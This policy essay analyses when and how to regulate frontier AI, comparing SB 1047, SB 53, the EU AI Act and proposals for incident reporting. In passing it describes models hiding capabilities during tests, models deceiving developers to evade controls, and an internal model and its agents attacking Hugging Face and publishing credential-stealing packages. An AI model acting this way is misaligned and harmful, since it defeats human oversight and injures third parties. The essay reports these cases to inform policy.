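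In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size instead of risk. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous but escape the law, which could give the public "a false sense of security". A large model would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

Newsom rejected waiting for proof of harm, though people often cite his veto as a decision to do so. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails. He asked for an analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, which is evidence a government can obtain before anyone is hurt. In the 30 days before the veto, he had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI.

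Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a statement from his office that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said leading AI researchers had helped to write it, and that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions, only voluntary promises that nobody could enforce. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi added that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. If Zvi was right, scientific uncertainty was a weak reason for the veto, because the bill let developers choose most of their own precautions.

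Newsom's objection to size as a test of danger is stronger. A regulator can measure computing power before training begins, but nobody can measure what the finished model will be able to do. A law that applies before training therefore has to rely on a crude measure, because a better one isn't available until the developer has built the model.

### Evidence that only a law can produce

A government that waits for evidence may wait a long time if companies hold most of it. To deal with this problem, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone the ban,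 but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies information people lack.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways the existing evidence understates the danger. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Subtle biases in a model are harder to test for than open insults, so researchers know less about them. A disaster can also follow a long run of success, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because a written record can make them lose a lawsuit.

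As a remedy, Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would produce evidence without assuming which risks are real. For example, developers would register powerful models whether or not they planned to release them, pay for outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the measures in full and five in part, and the United States had one, its AI Safety Institute.

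Casper and colleagues argue that industries have long used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and they compare his words to a very similar letter that members of Congress wrote against SB 1047. The comparison is weakened by the fact that cigarettes had been on sale for decades by 1965 and researchers had already linked them to cancer, so the tobacco companies were denying existing evidence. In 2024 nobody had observed an AI model cause mass casualties. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer parallel, since scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, though the chemicals responsible were already in wide use.

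One article they criticize, written by 17 researchers in 2024, called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose, which is a good reason to read it carefully but doesn't make its argument wrong. The researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", and a duty to report incidents is not that kind of policy. The two sides are closer on process rules than their language suggests.

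Opponents may still say that 15 duties are a heavy burden, or that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that the information will lead to stricter rules only if policymakers find it persuasive. The second answer is better, because promises by rich companies such as OpenAI or Google don't show that a new company can afford the work. Casper and colleagues also treat the cost of registering the wrong model as negligible paperwork, which may be true of one form but not of all 15 measures together.

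After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him, and they published their report in June 2025. They counted simulations, modelling and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, along with past harm. They recommended process rules: more disclosure, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed a law of this kind, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

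Whether that year was well spent depends on what one thinks of the result. That summer, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) had defended New York's RAISE Act and argued against holding out for a better bill. Critics complained of the act's vague terms and limited enforcement budgets. Salib, a sceptic of most AI regulation, replied that nearly every law has those faults, and that the critics were comparing a decent bill with an ideal federal one that Congress was unlikely to pass. He expected that if such bills failed, a worse law or none would follow.

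He was right about Congress, which had still not acted by December 2026. California did better than he predicted, because the governor signed a second bill, SB 53, within a year. But SB 53 does not require that developers have a way to shut a model down before they start to train it. The delay benefited people who thought SB 1047 was too strict and hurt those who wanted binding safeguards.

### Matching the law to the harm

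The case for waiting is much stronger for economic harms than for security harms. Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on the demonstrated capabilities of AI models and labour policy on their observed economic effects. In their view, a model that can help to design a pathogen is "concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available". Job losses and falling wages appear in statistics, so a government can usually observe them and adjust its response.

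Even for jobs, lawmakers can prepare while they wait to act. Sarma and colleagues point out that legislators need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining. If AI replaced many office workers at once, a government that began this work only after seeing the losses would leave people unprotected when they most needed help.

They also rightly qualify their rule for security. A capability that looks alarming in a test may make little difference to a real attacker, who still needs equipment, skill and money. The law should therefore respond to evidence that a model gives someone practical help, and officials can get that evidence only if they have access to the model before its release.

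These cases differ mainly in whether anyone can undo the harm. A legislature that is slow to deal with a misleading chatbot can still order the company to change it, but no legislature can recall open weights once people have copied them around the world. If lawmakers wait for the general release of such a model, they lose the most effective remedy. Gans's model of irreversible adoption leads to a similar conclusion.

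Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because one can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks of an early rule are harder to see. It can favour established companies, prevent people from publishing open models or stop defenders from using the tools that attackers will eventually have. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. A legislator who wants to restrict open weights should therefore be able to name the harm, explain how the model would contribute to it and say why a later law could not repair it.

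Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and demand guarantees of safety before development starts. It criticises laws that rely on safety tests before release. A developer may learn that a model is dangerous only after training it, and by then someone could steal it or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do.

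This would prevent the theft of a dangerous model, because the model would not exist. But it requires a decision when people know least, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The essay stresses that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. If so, a developer could rarely give an honest guarantee before training. The proposal makes more sense as a ban on a few types of system that governments can describe in advance than as a general condition for training large models.

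### Light rules that lawmakers can revise

AI companies already use rules that do not depend on a model's release. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have particular protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, a model might require stronger protections if it can automate simple cyberattacks against organisations with weak security.

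Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these commitments even though many are vague. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He writes that nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor and drug regulators can demand clinical trials, but nobody can collect statistics on AI systems that do not exist. Because good methods could take decades to develop, he wants companies to treat safety rules as they treat their products, by publishing an early version, trying it and improving it.

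The danger is that a company can loosen its promises as well as tighten them. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic made its policy more flexible after trying it out. That may have been a sensible correction, but when a company writes, interprets and amends its own rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed them because it learned something or because the change was convenient.

Legislators face the opposite problem, because they find it hard to revise anything. Each amendment means another political fight, and a new agency is difficult to abolish. Karnofsky suggests three ways to limit the damage from an early mistake:

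- A law can require companies to publish their safety practices and submit to outside audits, and leave the details to them.
- A government can set up an expert institute that publishes findings but has little power to enforce them.
- A law can tell courts in general terms how to handle lawsuits over actual or imminent harm.

Any of these approaches could include a compulsory review, like the one in Australia's cloning laws. A review ensures that lawmakers' choices are reexamined, but not that the law improves. When the American law on undetectable guns came up for renewal in 2013, Congress changed only the expiry date.

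Lawmakers could also write a statute that imposes stricter duties automatically once a model passes a test. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such tripwires. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about what it means when a model crosses it. Sarma and colleagues would rather use a threshold to force a reassessment, for example when AI systems can complete a several-week software project alone or when they do more than half of AI research. This avoids reacting automatically to a bad test, but it depends on officials being willing to act on what they find. When a harm is irreversible, an automatic pause while officials decide may be worth an occasional false alarm.

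### Telling officials in confidence

A developer can also tell the government about a dangerous capability without releasing the model or announcing it. The process would resemble responsible disclosure in computer security. A central government office would receive reports from developers and independent researchers, decide which ones were serious and send those to the agencies that could respond.

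Suppose a laboratory found during testing that its model could break into the systems that control power stations. The office could warn the agency responsible for electricity, which could work with the laboratory to find and repair the weaknesses before release. Meanwhile, legislators could start drafting a law. This would give officials most of what supporters of the availability argument expect from a release, without giving attackers the model.

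The comparison with computer security has limits, as EFF argued in the case of GPT-2. A confidential warning is most useful when its recipients can act on it, such as by fixing software or preparing a treatment. It is less useful against a harm that spreads through millions of ordinary users.

Companies have little reason to report a finding that could delay their product. If the law defines a dangerous capability vaguely, cautious companies may flood the receiving office with trivial reports while others send none. A serious report may still achieve nothing if no agency is responsible for that kind of threat. The review under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, so it does not require companies to report anything.

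Secrecy also creates political problems. Officials can use existing powers on the basis of a confidential report, but a legislature normally has to explain a new statute in public. The government might also want to keep a hacking capability for its own use instead of helping others defend against it. A law could reduce both problems by requiring officials to brief a legislative committee and to publish a summary once disclosure was safe.

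### When legal duties begin

Every law on dangerous AI needs a trigger, the fact that makes a duty apply. The trigger determines how far the law's duties depend on the technology being available, whatever the law's supporters say about precaution. Britain's 2001 cloning law, for instance, punishes placing a cloned embryo in a woman but not making one. The laws and bills on powerful AI models set their triggers at several points.

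| Law | Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Be able to shut the model down | Before initial training |
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer knows it will |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | A large company develops a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
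| SB 53 | Publish a report on a new model | Making the model available to others |

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that never intends to do so can argue that the duty does not apply to it.

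Under the Act, a developer can place a model on the market by supplying it for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. If Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a European company through Project Glasswing, it may have placed the model on the EU market without releasing it to the public. The argument would be much weaker if the partners used the model only outside Europe.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describes a similar trigger for one duty in California, where a developer must post its report before making a new model available to third parties. Gated access would count, because a vetted partner is a third party. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against disasters that could kill more than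 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A model that nobody sells

To see how much these triggers matter, suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the EU's threshold and three times California's. Its staff use the model for research, and nobody outside the company ever gets access.

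In the EU, the company probably has no duties. The AI Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the law and AI think tank LawAI, notes that some arguments would extend the Act further. On one view, a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must comply from the start of development, although enforcement must wait until launch. Developers of identical models could then have different duties because of their plans, which can change.

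California requires more of the company, which must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it governs internal use and protects unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires the company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company does not have to publish a report on the model itself, because no third party receives the model. It also does not need permission to keep using the model.

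LawAI points out that the duty to send summaries covers only the assessments the company chooses to carry out. This weakens the duty, because the company can limit what it has to tell the state by investigating less.

If the model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network but nobody is injured, California might never hear about it. Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if there is an imminent danger of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). However, LawAI explains that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developers to get around their controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

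This is close to what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal model it did not intend to release. It reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI thinks the clearest legal reason for reporting it was that agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

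The EU's definition of a serious incident is another obstacle because it covers harm to property but perhaps not a purely digital break-in. Legislators wrote it for finished AI products and did not change it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident.

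These gaps support arguments both for and against waiting. California legislators wrote their definition before anyone had seen AI agents attack a company on their own, and it did not cover the attack that later occurred, much as Britain's first cloning law did not cover the method used to create Dolly. Supporters of waiting can argue that experience would have produced better wording. But without SB 53, California would have had no reporting system to amend. A 2026 executive order now directs state officials to recommend a definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

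LawAI wants California to require reports of escapes, autonomous cyberattacks and thefts of unreleased weights whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants the duty to cover all of a leading developer's models, because more efficient training will soon let smaller ones match today's best. Newsom made a similar point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was large enough to fall under SB 53.

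Liability law can apply to an AI system whether or not it is available. A bill in New Jersey, A5090, would let the state's attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever an AI developer's system engages in criminal conduct, even if the developer has never released it. An article that LawAI lists argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm regardless of how careful it was, partly because legislators can adopt it without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Strict liability would give the Californian company a reason to secure its model before anything went wrong. But victims can recover only what a company can pay, so liability is a poor substitute for prevention if the harm could be catastrophic.

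California's rules also limit who learns about an unreleased model. The state may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but LawAI finds no similar authority to share companies' summaries of risk from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services could receive a warning about a dangerous unreleased model but have no clear power to share the warning with the legislators who would have to write a law.
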